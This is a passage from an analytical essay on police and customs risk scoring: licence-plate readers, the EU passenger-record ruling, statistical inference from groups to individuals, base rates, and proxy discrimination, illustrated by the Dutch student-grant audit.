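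The third question also arises in practice. Flock Safety, a large American supplier of licence-plate readers, advertised in 2025 that its software could flag suspicious movements and show which vehicles were often seen together. According to Stanley, files that *Wired* later obtained showed that police could also use Flock's newer system to search arrest records, case files and databases from commercial data brokers.

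The best argument for the Commission's view is that a plate identifies a car, not its driver. Families share cars, people lend them to friends, and a rental car's history belongs to dozens of strangers. "Vehicle-focused" is an accurate description of a rental car's history, which is therefore a poor basis for suspecting the current driver. But police use a car's history, and even gaps in it, to judge the driver. The officer who stopped Knowles told her he had thought she was lying about New Orleans because the system showed no readings there.

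An example in the Commission's draft gives a better test than the draft's own phrase. In it, a system helps police search for a missing child by analysing the movements of registered sex offenders in the neighbourhood. The Commission calls this profiling because the system uses personal data to evaluate and predict how people behave. A system that searches months of plate readings for smugglers does the same, and the plate makes the data personal. The Commission's entry on plate readers concerns those that look for specific vehicles, so it is best read as covering the camera and the lookup, with any software that analyses the stored readings classified separately.

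Scoring a journey and judging the traveller are easy to confuse in practice because both use the same cameras. In Roermond, the police used one database for stops and immediately deleted any readings from it that produced no hit. They kept every car's movements for a month in a second database, used to learn about crime patterns, without pseudonymising them.

### Air passengers and pre-determined criteria

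In air travel, there is no vehicle to score in place of the traveller. Airlines hold a passenger name record (PNR) for each booking, and an EU directive requires them to pass these data to a police unit in each member state, which uses them to search for terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the system, and in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), case C-817/19, the Court of Justice of the EU upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

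The screening works in four steps:

1. The unit's software compares the booking data with police databases of wanted people or objects, or with pre-determined criteria.
2. If something matches, a member of staff reviews that passenger individually.
3. The unit passes the case on only if the review leaves grounds for a reasonable suspicion.
4. The police or other authority may not take a decision that significantly affects the passenger because of the automated result alone.

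Nobody in the case argued that the software scored flights. It is meant to find people the police did not already suspect. The judges therefore did not need to decide whether an itinerary is personal, and turned to how the authorities may pick out a passenger.

The judges held that the word "pre-determined" excludes machine-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. They also reasoned that such technology is opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program picked out a particular passenger. The human review would then be pointless, and the passenger could not effectively challenge the result in court.

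The two reasons lead to different answers for a model that stops learning before it is used. Suppose a police unit trains a neural network on past smugglers' bookings, has an expert approve it and leaves it unchanged for a year. Its weights are literally pre-determined and don't change without human intervention. But the reviewer still cannot say why the network picked out a passenger, so the second reason applies. A short list of criteria would satisfy both reasons, even with weights estimated from data, if somebody could explain those weights. The judgment's reasoning seems to favour criteria that people can read, whatever method produced them.

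The judges also barred criteria based on sensitive traits such as ethnic origin, religion and health, a list roughly the same as the one in Article 9 of the GDPR. Neutrally worded criteria are barred too if they put people with one of these traits at a particular disadvantage. Nationality is not on the list, although recital 42 of the AI Act names it as a trait. The authorities may instead use "specific features in the factual conduct of persons" as they prepare for and make a flight, if experience suggests that people who act that way may be involved in serious crime. The criteria must also take account of circumstances that count in a passenger's favour.

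The rule about conduct works well for the clearest cases. The judges cited the Commission's example of a trafficking network that bought air tickets with stolen credit cards. Using a stolen card is wrong wherever the passenger is going. A short stay or a roundabout route is also conduct, but innocent people often make both kinds of trip. If every choice of route counts as factual conduct, the rule permits most of what the Border Patrol looks for, and the main protection left is human review. In the American stops that review was weak or absent, and an officer who invents a lane violation has no reason to look for circumstances in the driver's favour.

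The judgment binds the units that screen passenger records, and these safeguards do not automatically apply to police who use similar criteria to screen cars. However, the Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), says that without a genuine terrorist threat, EU law prevents a member state from collecting and processing such data on all flights within the Union or on other forms of transport within it. A state may still select particular routes, travel patterns or airports where specific indications justify it.

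### From hunches to patterns

Officers judged travellers by their routes long before they had software for it. A former Border Patrol official told Tau and Burke that the programme was a more sophisticated version of what agents used to do in the field. Agents developed hunches about which vehicles or routes smugglers might use, found a legal basis for a stop, such as speeding, and questioned the driver. On this view, the plate readers have not created a new kind of judgement, and people who object to them should have objected to the hunches too.

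The comparison is fair as far as the inference goes. An agent who thinks a rented car on a back road is probably driven by a smuggler is drawing a conclusion about the driver. But the agent can only form a hunch about cars that pass him, and he sees each for a few seconds. Software can reach much further, as in the case of David Zayas, which Forbes reported in 2023. Police in Westchester County, north of New York City, used an AI tool to search 1.6 billion plate records from the previous two years, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *This AI Watches Millions Of Cars Daily And Tells Cops*. The tool found that Zayas's car had made nine trips from Massachusetts to New York over ten months, with short stays and on routes drug traffickers use. Police stopped him in March 2022 and found crack cocaine, a pistol and $34,000 in cash.

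The tool was right about Zayas. No roadside officer could have noticed the pattern, because it appeared only across ten months of readings. Police could find it only by recording the movements of everyone on those roads. We can tell little from one correct result about how many drivers with similar patterns were visiting a parent or a girlfriend, which depends on how rare traffickers are among them.

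The other difference is whether the police can give reasons. A court can ask an agent what he saw, and he has to answer in words that a judge can assess. With hand-written criteria like Roermond's, the police can at least produce the list if ordered to. If a model has learned weights for hundreds of features, they may only be able to say that the trip resembled earlier trips by smugglers in some combination that nobody has put into words. Such a model could also give weight to places where members of one community visit each other, even if nobody decided to target that community.

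One advantage of software over hunches is that a police force can log every flag a system raises and compare it with what officers find. Hunches leave no record, so nobody can check whether an agent is right one time in two or one time in fifty, or whether his hunches mostly concern Latino drivers. If the system did better than the agents and stopped fewer innocent people, drivers would benefit.

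Pretext stops remove this advantage. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, notes that the real reason for such stops came out only through drivers' questions and court proceedings. If police record an obstructed plate as the reason for a stop, the record can't be used to measure how often the system raises false suspicions.

Requiring officers to write down their reasons seems to help even without software. Amnesty International cites a Spanish trial in which officers had to record the grounds and result of every stop on a form. Stops fell from 958 a month to 396, and the share that uncovered an offence rose from 6% to 17%. Police found slightly more offences with the forms, about 67 a month compared with 57 before, though a trial like this cannot rule out other causes.

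## Can data about a group establish a fact about one person?

A fraud model learns from earlier frauds, a crime map from earlier burglaries, and a customs model from lorries that officers have already opened. The risk score for a new lorry therefore describes lorries like it, and somebody has to decide how much the score shows about that particular lorry. Lawyers and forensic scientists have argued about that step for decades, mostly with people in mind, but much of the argument also applies to lorries.

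### General findings and single cases

Scientists study whether benzene causes leukaemia, while a court has to decide whether benzene caused a particular plaintiff's leukaemia. In *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014) use the term G2i for any reasoning from a finding about a population to a claim about one person. They divide expert testimony into framework evidence, which describes the general finding, and diagnostic evidence, which applies it to the case. A sound framework is necessary for a diagnosis but may not be sufficient.

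Psychologists have good evidence that people identify strangers less reliably when the stranger is of another race or is holding a weapon. Nearly all of them also agree that this research does not allow an expert to tell a jury that a particular witness is wrong, or that she has a 27% chance of being right. Many American courts accept that limit and let the expert explain the research without discussing the witnesses in the case. A North Carolina court took the opposite view in 2007, when it approved the exclusion of an expert who had not interviewed the witnesses or visited the crime scene, and so asked for a judgment about individual witnesses that the research cannot support.

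Forensic examiners make a similar distinction. A class characteristic, such as the size and tread of a shoe, narrows the source to a group. An individual characteristic, such as a cut across the heel, is supposed to narrow it to a single shoe. But according to a brief by the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience, nobody can establish that the marks on a cartridge case came from one particular gun. An "individual" mark is then better understood as a very rare one, and its value as evidence depends on how many other guns would have left the same mark.

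A flag places a journey in a group with the others that the system flags, and how much it proves depends on how many of those journeys are innocent. If a company tests its model on a million past journeys, the results are framework evidence, meaning evidence about journeys in general. Saying that the lorry now at the barrier is one of the criminal ones is a diagnosis, meaning a conclusion about one case, and the test results do not settle it.

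### Seven earlier trips

In December 1991 Charles Shonubi flew into New York from Lagos. A customs inspector became suspicious and sent him for an X-ray, and over the next two days he passed 103 balloons of heroin. A chemist weighed the heroin in four balloons picked at random and used the result to estimate a total of 427.4 grams. A jury convicted Shonubi of importing it.

The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, found that Shonubi had made seven earlier trips to Nigeria since September 1990, and treated all of them as smuggling trips. The federal sentencing guidelines counted drugs from uncharged trips as if a jury had convicted him of those trips too. Weinstein therefore multiplied 427.4 grams by eight, which raised the sentencing range from 78–97 months to 151–188 months, and sentenced him to 151 months.

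In 1993 the appeal court rejected the multiplication and required "specific evidence" of the quantities, such as drug records, admissions or live testimony. Weinstein responded with an elaborate hearing, much of which relied on records of 117 other Nigerians whom officers had caught at the same airport with swallowed heroin during the same period. *United States v. Shonubi* (Newman, 1997), the second appeal ruling, goes through the hearing's estimates one by one.

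| Who estimated | Method | Total for eight trips |
|---|---|---|
| Weinstein, first sentence | The last load times eight | 3,419 g |
| Government's statistician | Seven loads drawn at random from the 117 couriers, repeated 100,000 times, plus the known load | 75% chance of more than 3,140 g |
| Court-appointed experts | A first load equal to the smallest of the 117, rising to the known load | 1,930 g, or 1,479 g with slower learning |
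| Weinstein, second sentence | His own low guess for each trip, times his probability that Shonubi was smuggling on it | 2,110 g |

One of the court's experts filled 103 balloons with a pound of powdered sugar to understand the task. Newman notes no indication that the expert also swallowed them.

Weinstein settled on a quantity between 1,000 and 3,000 grams and again imposed 151 months. The appeal court overturned the sentence a second time. Newman wrote that the law required evidence of what Shonubi himself had done, and the records covered only 117 other people. Estimating the last load from four balloons was different because all of the balloons were his, and his lawyers had not objected to it. The trial court had to resentence him on 427.4 grams. In its 1997 opinion, also called *United States v. Shonubi*, it accepted the shorter sentence as fairer but described the appeal court's reasoning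 as "of dubious validity".

The appeal court's result is hard to defend as arithmetic. If Shonubi smuggled on the earlier trips, the total was certainly more than 427.4 grams, and every estimate in the table is at least three times that. But the 117 couriers were a poor sample. The chemist chose the balloons at random, whereas the 117 were in the records because officers had caught them. Couriers with bigger loads may be easier to catch, and if so, the records overstate a typical load. Shonubi had also got through seven times, so he was unusual among couriers who were caught.

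### Which group?

Weinstein could instead have compared Shonubi with toll collectors, since Shonubi had a day job collecting tolls on the George Washington Bridge. The average toll collector presumably carries no heroin. A reference class is the group whose statistics are used to estimate something about one member, and the choice of class can decide the answer. Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that this difficulty affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that do not define it as a frequency.

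A reference class defined by everything known about a person contains only that person, so it provides no statistics. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, treats choosing a class as the same kind of choice statisticians make when they fit a curve to data. A class that is too narrow is like a curve that bends to pass through every point, including those there by chance, while one that is too broad is like a straight line through data that obviously curve. Statisticians have formulas that score how well a model balances these two errors, and Cheng would apply them to reference classes. He concedes that nobody can find the single best class this way, but a judge only needs to know which of the classes proposed by the two sides is better.

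Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, replies that a simpler method usually works. A feature is relevant if it correlates with the outcome, and the right class contains the cases that share all the relevant features. Being a Nigerian courier at that airport was reasonably relevant to how much heroin Shonubi carried, but collecting tolls was not. Sometimes, however, the right class contains almost no cases and the broader classes give conflicting rates. Franklin's example is Jones, a Texan philosopher. If 99% of Texans are millionaires and 1% of philosophers are, and nobody has data on Texan philosophers, there is no agreed way to work out the chance that Jones is a millionaire.

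Machine learning automates much of what Cheng and Franklin recommend. Training selects features that correlate with wrongdoing, and tests on unseen cases catch models that have learned chance patterns. But machine learning leaves out the contest between two sides over which class to use. Suppose that one in 500 vans on a certain road at three in the morning carries contraband, but only one in 50,000 of the florists' vans going to the flower market does. If the model has no input for the driver's trade, it gives a florist the score for vans in general. He could propose florists as the class in court, but at the roadside he doesn't know that anybody has put him in a class.

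Vendors often answer such worries by showing that their scores are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of trips scored at 5% turn out to be criminal. If this holds for both men and women, they may say that a 5% score means the same thing for both. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration does not guarantee this, because each person belongs to many groups. For example, among trips scored at 5%, the true rate could be 5% for both men and women but 1% for local drivers and 9% for visitors.

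An agency can reduce the problem by using its million trips to find such groups and correct the scores. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* similarly argues that making many predictions at once eases the reference-class problem, but that the problem remains for a single forecast about one individual. This helps the agency, which cares about all million forecasts, more than the florist, who cares about only one.

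### A probability for one person

Psychologists had a bitter version of this dispute over risk instruments, questionnaires that convert facts about an offender into a probability that he will be violent again. Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Precision of actuarial risk assessment instruments*, examined two of the best known. One of them, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, sorts people into nine categories using 12 items. For each category they calculated a 95% confidence interval for the group and another for a single member:

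| Category | People in the original study | Share who were violent again | Interval for the group | Interval for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71 | 8% | 4–17% | 0–82% |
| 5 | 116 | 35% | 27–44% | 3–91% |
| 8 | 29 | 76% | 58–88% | 12–99% |

The individual intervals overlap almost completely. Hart and colleagues concluded that the margins of error at the individual level made the results "virtually meaningless", and that professionals should use such tests with great caution or not at all.

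They got these figures by taking a standard formula for the uncertainty of a sample percentage and setting the sample size to one. They admitted that the procedure was ad hoc, but reported that it gave similar results to better methods on their own data. They illustrated it with a card game in which a player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. The player can expect to win 74–76% of the time over 10,000 deals, but the formula gives a range of 12–99% for one deal.

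Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, call such arguments "seriously mistaken". A confidence interval puts bounds on a fixed quantity, such as the true rate of violence in a category, and its width depends on how much data went into the estimate. The 35% came from 116 people. Setting the sample size to one describes a study of a single offender, whose observed rate could only be 0% or 100%.

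Hart and colleagues mistakenly treated uncertainty about what will happen as uncertainty about the probability. In the card game, a quarter of the cards are diamonds and the player loses only if he is dealt one, so his chance of winning the next deal is exactly 75%, and no interval is needed. He can't know whether he will win, but he knows the odds.

They replied that a probability makes no sense for an individual, who either will or will not be violent, and that a hidden "propensity" to violence is a metaphysical abstraction. Imrey and Dawid offer a way to make sense of individual risk. They picture a person whose threshold for violence varies from day to day and who meets provocations at random. His risk is the share of his possible futures in which he reoffends. On this account, a group's risk is the average of its members' risks.

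Individual risks may differ widely from that average. Category 5 could consist of 116 people who each have a 35% risk, or of 58 people at 10% and 58 at 60%. The recorded outcomes cannot distinguish the two cases, because they show only whether each person reoffended. Hart and colleagues were therefore right to doubt that 35% describes any particular man, but their intervals do not measure how far his risk might be from 35%. Without other information about him, 35% is still the best estimate.

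Imrey and Dawid take no position on whether courts should use the instruments, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to rule on their use in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The sentencing judge had referred to Eric Loomis's scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending. The Supreme Court upheld his sentence, but ruled that a score may not determine whether somebody goes to prison or for how long. It also required presentence reports that include the scores to warn judges, among other things, that the scores rest on group data and can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.

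The warning is accurate but gives a judge little guidance on what to do next. It classifies the score as what Faigman and colleagues call framework evidence, yet the report puts the score beside one man's name. The warning would be equally true of an excellent instrument and a useless one. The groups in Jorgensen and colleagues' workshop that rejected software for rating individuals went further than the Wisconsin court, because they objected to the premise rather than to how developers had implemented it. The AI Act's ban is closer to their position, since it rests on the presumption of innocence and a warning would not satisfy it.

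### What one flag is worth

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it detects is rare enough. If a system scores a million journeys, of which 100 are criminal, and flags 90% of the criminal journeys and 1% of the innocent ones, it will flag 90 criminal journeys and 9,999 innocent ones.

| | Criminal | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journeys | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
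| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of 0.9%. A seller could truthfully advertise that the system catches nine in ten criminals and clears 99% of innocent drivers, even though more than 99% of the people it flags are innocent. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one innocent journey in 11,000.

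The flag still carries information, because it raises the chance that a journey is criminal from one in 10,000 to one in 112. Forensic scientists call 90% divided by 1%, which is 90, a likelihood ratio. As in the example of Ada and Ben, it multiplies the prior odds:

odds that the journey is criminal = (1/9,999) × 90 ≈ 0.009.

The ratio stays at 90 whatever else is known, but the probability that a flagged lorry is carrying drugs also depends on the evidence officers already have. If an informant's tip gives a lorry a one in ten chance of carrying drugs, a flag raises the odds to (1/9) × 90 = 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. The European Commission's rule that objective facts must come before the software has a statistical justification as well as a legal one, because a flag can strengthen a suspicion that already has some basis but provides little basis by itself.

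Forensic researchers have started to use machine learning in this scheme. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) combines neural networks with Bayesian probability. An equivalent system for journeys would report "90 times as common among criminal journeys" instead of "high risk", and leave the prior odds to somebody who knows the case. The reference-class problem would remain, because the 1% comes from a set of innocent journeys that somebody chose.

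The false alarms also add up for each driver. If a driver makes 200 innocent journeys and each has a 1% chance of a flag, his chance of at least one flag is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

This assumes that the flags are independent, so that being flagged on one trip doesn't change a driver's chance of being flagged on the next. Real flags probably aren't, because a nurse who drives the same back road to the same night shift looks the same every time. In the extreme case, the system flags 1% of innocent drivers on all 200 of their trips and never flags the others. The false-alarm rate per trip is still 1%, but the same drivers are always under suspicion.

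Independence matters just as much when an agency counts flags. Suppose that one driver in 10,000 smuggles on every trip, and the system flags both of a driver's two trips. If the flags are independent, each multiplies the odds by 90, so the odds are (1/9,999) × 90 × 90 and the driver is 45% likely to be a smuggler. If the nurse's road causes both flags, the second adds nothing and the chance that she is a smuggler stays below 1%. An agency that treats repeated flags as mounting evidence needs to know whether they are independent.

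### Is all evidence statistical?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a show with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid. The organiser picks one spectator at random and sues him for not paying. The chance that he did not pay is 50.1%, and a civil court normally requires only a probability above 50%. Most people nevertheless feel that the spectator should win.

Frederick Schauer, an American law professor, has long argued against treating group data as a separate and inferior kind of evidence, because all evidence depends on generalisations. We trust an eyewitness, for example, because witnesses are generally reliable at that distance and in that light. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026) accept this in *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, noting that even a DNA match identifies somebody only through traits that other people could share. They still think profiles are weak evidence,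 because a profile gives no information about the crime on trial.

The main example is *United States v. Vue*, a 1994 drug case in Minneapolis against two Hmong brothers. According to the police data, people of Hmong ancestry made up 6% of the population and 95% of the smuggling cases. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a likelihood ratio of about 15. If a package of drugs sent to the brothers' address had already made their guilt 50% likely, their ancestry would raise that probability above 90%.

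Di Bello and colleagues say that this calculation swaps one hypothesis for another. The figures may support the claim that somebody has committed some drug crime at some time, but the jury has to decide whether the brothers committed this one. To use the profile for that, we would need to know how common it is among people who commit this kind of crime, in this kind of place and in this way, and usually nobody knows.

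They illustrate this with burglary. Suppose that 1% of the population has a previous conviction, and that the share among burglars varies with where and when they work:

| Burglaries | Burglars with a previous conviction |
|---|---|
| Wealthy area, daytime | 40% |
| Wealthy area, night | 70% |
| Poor area, daytime | 90% |
| Poor area, night | 95% |
| Average, if all four are equally common | 74% |

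A prosecutor who uses the average gets a likelihood ratio of 74, but the right figure for a daytime burglary in a wealthy area is 40.

But a ratio of 40 is still large. On these numbers, a previous conviction would be strong evidence against a suspect, and it would be worthless only if the burglars in question were no more likely than anyone else to have one. Di Bello and colleagues would answer that in a real case the figure is unknown, like the accuracy of a witness when nobody knows how far away she stood. That is a good reason to distrust the number 74, but it does not show that the profile has no value as evidence, and I think they claim more than their example supports.

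Other philosophers look for a link between the evidence and the facts. Some ask whether the evidence would have been different if the defendant were innocent. His fingerprints would probably not be on the drugs, but his ancestry would be the same. Martin Smith asks whether the defendant's innocence would need explaining, given the evidence. It would if his fingerprints were on the packaging, but not if he merely fit a profile, because many innocent people do. Di Bello and colleagues think these tests work because they tacitly require evidence about a particular time and place.

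Ross argues against rejecting bare statistics across the board, pointing to civil litigation over pharmaceutical and industrial negligence in which they were decisive. Cheng notes that most American courts let a cancer patient go before a jury if studies show that an exposure at least doubled the risk. If 10 people get a disease in an unexposed group and 20 get it in an exposed group of the same size, the exposure accounts for about half of the 20 cases, though nobody can tell which ones. A court that refused such evidence would leave all 20 without compensation.

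### Do event scores escape the problem?

A score for a trip depends on other people's conduct as much as the estimates in Shonubi's case did. The government's statistician drew seven loads at random from other couriers' trips, and a customs model estimates what is in a lorry from what officers found in others. Scoring the event instead of the person still requires an inference from a group to an individual, but it changes which group the data describe, and this helps in one important way.

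An officer at the barrier wants to know which trips tend to be criminal. Data about trips can show this, while data about people show who tends to offend. If a driver makes 200 trips and carries drugs on one of them, his nationality can't help the officer pick out that trip, because it is the same on all 200. A mismatch between the declared and actual weight can help, because it varies from trip to trip.

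The advantage belongs only to features that would be different if the trip were innocent, and many features of events would not be:

| Feature | Would it probably be different if the trip were innocent? |
|---|---|
| Load heavier than declared | Yes, because hidden goods have weight |
| Ticket bought with a stolen card | Yes |
| Detour around a checkpoint | Often, though people who live there use the same road |
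| Known trafficking route | Seldom, because most traffic on it is going that way anyway |
| Driver's nationality | No |

Recital 42 of the AI Act gives trafficking routes as an example of what risk analysis may use, and nationality as an example of what it may not. By the philosophers' test, the two are similar. For someone who drives such a route to work every day, the route is as constant as their nationality, and the analysis will give them the same score every morning for a reason unrelated to smuggling.

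Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, points out that courts start with a wrong and ask whether the defendant did it, rather than starting with a defendant and looking for something he may have done. A scoring system starts with a million journeys and no known crime, so its evidence cannot yet be specific to one. That is a reason to accept weaker evidence for opening a container, since the search will usually show whether there was a crime. It is also a reason not to use the score in court, where a particular crime is at issue and the score is still a fact about other lorries.

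The appeal court in Shonubi's case had also refused to rely on his own history, even though that would seem to meet the objection that the data describe strangers. In 1993, before anyone mentioned the 117 couriers, the only figure it had was the amount he carried on his last trip, and it would not let the judge assume that he had carried the same amount on the other seven. What a person did on one trip is evidence about his habits, but the court wanted evidence about each trip. A model that scores tonight's journey from the driver's past ones comes closer to profiling him, and it still does not show what is in the lorry.

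## When does a neutral event feature discriminate by proxy?

A customs model that leaves out the driver's nationality can still give higher scores to foreign drivers' trips if it uses a feature correlated with nationality, such as the choice of road. Such a feature is called a proxy because it stands in for a trait the model was not given. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about when using a proxy amounts to discrimination.

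### Direct, indirect and proxy discrimination

Under European law, an authority discriminates directly when it treats somebody worse because of a protected trait, for example by searching a lorry because the driver is Romanian. It discriminates indirectly when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage. An authority can discriminate indirectly without intending to, but it can justify the rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) cites a Spanish pension case in which the EU's Court of Justice found that a rule about part-time work discriminated indirectly against women, because more than 80% of Spain's part-time workers were women. American lawyers call the two kinds disparate treatment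 and disparate impact.

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define proxy discrimination as a special case of disparate impact in which a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful at least partly because it does so. They imagine a life insurer whose AI charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Members are relatively likely to have a family history of these cancers, which is presumably why membership predicts claims. The insurer is therefore discriminating by proxy on genetic grounds.

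Black applicants would also pay more on average, but Prince and Schwarcz do not count this as proxy discrimination by race. If factors such as income and access to healthcare explain any racial difference in life expectancy, membership would predict claims equally well even if the insurer knew everyone's race.

Computer scientists often use a looser definition. Holstege and colleagues describe proxies as characteristics that correlate with a demographic group and disadvantage it, and by that definition the Facebook group is a proxy for race too. They measure the disadvantage with demographic parity, which requires a system to flag the same share of every group. This measure shows which groups are flagged more often, but not why a feature is predictive. A court needs to know both to decide whether a feature is justified.

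### How a road picks up the weight of a nationality

Suppose that the chance of officers finding contraband on a trip is

risk = α + βx + γA + noise.

Here x is 1 if the trip takes the coast road and 0 if it takes the motorway, and A is 1 if the driver is foreign and 0 if he is not. The effect of the road itself is β, and the effect of the driver's nationality is γ. A model that knows both x and A can estimate the two effects separately. If the developer leaves out A, the model fits a line to x alone, and the slope of the best line is Cov(x, risk)/Var(x). Substituting the formula for risk, with noise unrelated to x, gives

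weight on x = β + γ × Cov(x, A)/Var(x).

The last term is the part of A's effect that moves onto x. When x and A are both yes-or-no variables, Cov(x, A)/Var(x) is the share of drivers on the coast road who are foreign minus the same share on the motorway.

In the following invented example, the road has no effect of its own:

| | Foreign drivers | Domestic drivers | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast road | 120 finds in 4,000 trips | 10 finds in 1,000 trips | 2.6% |
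| Motorway | 30 finds in 1,000 trips | 40 finds in 4,000 trips | 1.4% |

Officers find contraband on 3% of foreign drivers' trips and 1% of domestic drivers' trips, whichever road they take. So β is zero and γ is two percentage points. Foreign drivers make 80% of the trips on the coast road and 20% of those on the motorway, a difference of 0.6. The model therefore gives the coast road a weight of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 percentage points, which is the gap between the rates at which officers find contraband on the two roads, 2.6% and 1.4%.

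Leaving out nationality shrinks the gap between the average scores of foreign and domestic drivers from 2 points to 0.72, with foreign drivers now at 2.36% and domestic drivers at 1.64%. But a domestic driver on the coast road now scores 2.6% instead of 1%, because of who else drives there. The model passes the swap test because the driver is not an input.

An overweight load, by contrast, can predict risk directly, because hidden goods add weight. Suppose it raises the risk by four points, whoever is driving, and foreign drivers carry 55% of the overweight loads and 45% of the others. If the developer leaves out nationality, the model's weight on this feature is 4 + 2 × 0.1 = 4.2 points. About 5% of that comes from nationality, compared with 100% of the weight on the coast road.

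Prince and Schwarcz's phrase "at least in part" seems to make even the weighbridge a case of proxy discrimination, so the standard is too strict to be useful. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that American lawmakers could cap how much a variable may act as a proxy. The share of a feature's weight that comes from the omitted trait is one quantity they could cap.

Measuring that share requires fitting the model with and without the trait and comparing the weights, which an agency that does not record nationality cannot do. The comparison also assumes that the records reflect actual smuggling rates. The two-point difference might exist only because officers searched foreign drivers three times as often, in which case the model raises the score of everyone who uses the coast road because of whom the officers chose to search. And if officers had searched the coast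 road more often regardless of who was driving, the road would keep some weight even after the developer added nationality, and the test would wrongly suggest that the road predicts smuggling.

### Do rules about inputs work?

Prince and Schwarcz argue that the simplest rule against discrimination, forbidding inputs such as race, does little to stop AI from discriminating. A model that cannot use a predictive trait comes to rely on other variables that carry the same information. If a regulator also forbids the obvious ones, such as postcodes, the model relies on less obvious ones.

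In the coast road example, suppose the customs service removes the road from the model but leaves in the fuel card used to buy the diesel. If 70% of the drivers with one card are foreign and 30% of the other drivers are, the difference of 0.4 gives that card a weight of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 points. A model with hundreds of features can combine many such hints. Payment histories contain plenty of them and reveal a customer's sex fairly reliably.

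In its 2011 *Test-Achats* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice barred insurers from pricing by sex. *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince, 2020) gives the example of a car insurer whose model uses data on who shops at a men's clothing store. Shopping there has nothing to do with driving, but it can predict claims because it indicates the driver's sex. An insurer could obey a ban on using sex and still bring back part of the price difference between men and women through shopping data, perhaps without noticing.

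The law professor Talia Gillis and a co-author point out that many American credit rules were developed to challenge human discretion in setting prices and give little guidance when lenders use sophisticated statistics and many factors. A loan officer who is barred from asking about religion usually does not know the applicant's religion, but a model can treat applicants differently by religion without having that information, as long as enough of its inputs vary with it.

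This argument has good replies, though none justifies every input rule. Even in the example above, which favors the argument, removing nationality cut the gap between the groups by almost two thirds. A rule about inputs is also easy to enforce, because an inspector can read a list of features in an afternoon.

The more important reply is that an omitted trait moves weight onto other features only when the model has no feature that explains the outcome better. Suppose men have more accidents than women only because they drive further. If the insurer records distance, sex has no remaining effect for the clothing-store feature to pick up, and γ is zero. Prince and Schwarcz accept this. They warn about traits whose predictive power no innocuous feature in the data captures more directly, and genetic risk fits that description much better than driving habits do. They also cite a study, which Schwarcz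 co-wrote, of whether one car insurer's credit scores were a proxy for income. The scores had no disparate impact by income at that insurer, so they were not a proxy for it.

This favours event features that would be different if the trip were innocent, such as signs of hidden weight or a stolen card. The better a model can detect these, the less it gains from inferring the driver's personal traits. Roads, times of day and places are more likely to act as proxies for those traits.

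### The Dutch student grant checks

The best-documented proxy case involves three features and no machine learning. Dutch students who live away from their parents get a higher grant, and some claim it while secretly living at home. From 2012 to 2023 the government's student finance agency, DUO, gave every recipient a risk score between 0 and 180. Students scored higher if they were in vocational education, young or registered at an address close to their parents'. Staff then worked through the scored students and chose whom to visit.

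DUO scored students rather than events, but the distance between two postcodes is the kind of impersonal fact that models of routes or deliveries also use.

The Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit tested the process with group figures from the national statistics office. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compares students of Dutch origin with those of non-European background, meaning students born outside Europe or with a parent born there. For 2014, when 248,650 students received the grant, it found these differences:

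| Step | Likelihood for students of non-European background, relative to students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| The profile rates the student as high risk | 2.0 times |
| Staff select the student for a visit | 6.2 times |
| Inspectors visit and find no misuse | 3.0 times |

The features explain the first row. More than 42% of students who lived within a kilometre of their parents, but not at the same postcode, had a non-European background, compared with 11% of those who lived 50 to 500 kilometres away. The share was 63% in the lowest level of vocational education and 13% at universities. Age worked in the other direction, because students with a non-European background tended to be older and the profile gave more points to younger students, but this did not offset the other two features.

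Staff widened the gap. Among students the profile had rated as high risk, those of non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to get a visit as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and suggests that the working instructions may be the cause. Officials skipped student houses, paid attention to students registered with relatives, and considered the distance to the parents, which the profile had already counted. According to Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), students who shared a postcode with their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit.

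An audit of the profile alone could have missed this. In 2019 the profile rated students of non-European background as high risk 0.9 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Many students of non-European background were migrants whose parents' address DUO did not know, so the profile put them in a separate "unknown" category. Staff still selected students of non-European background 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

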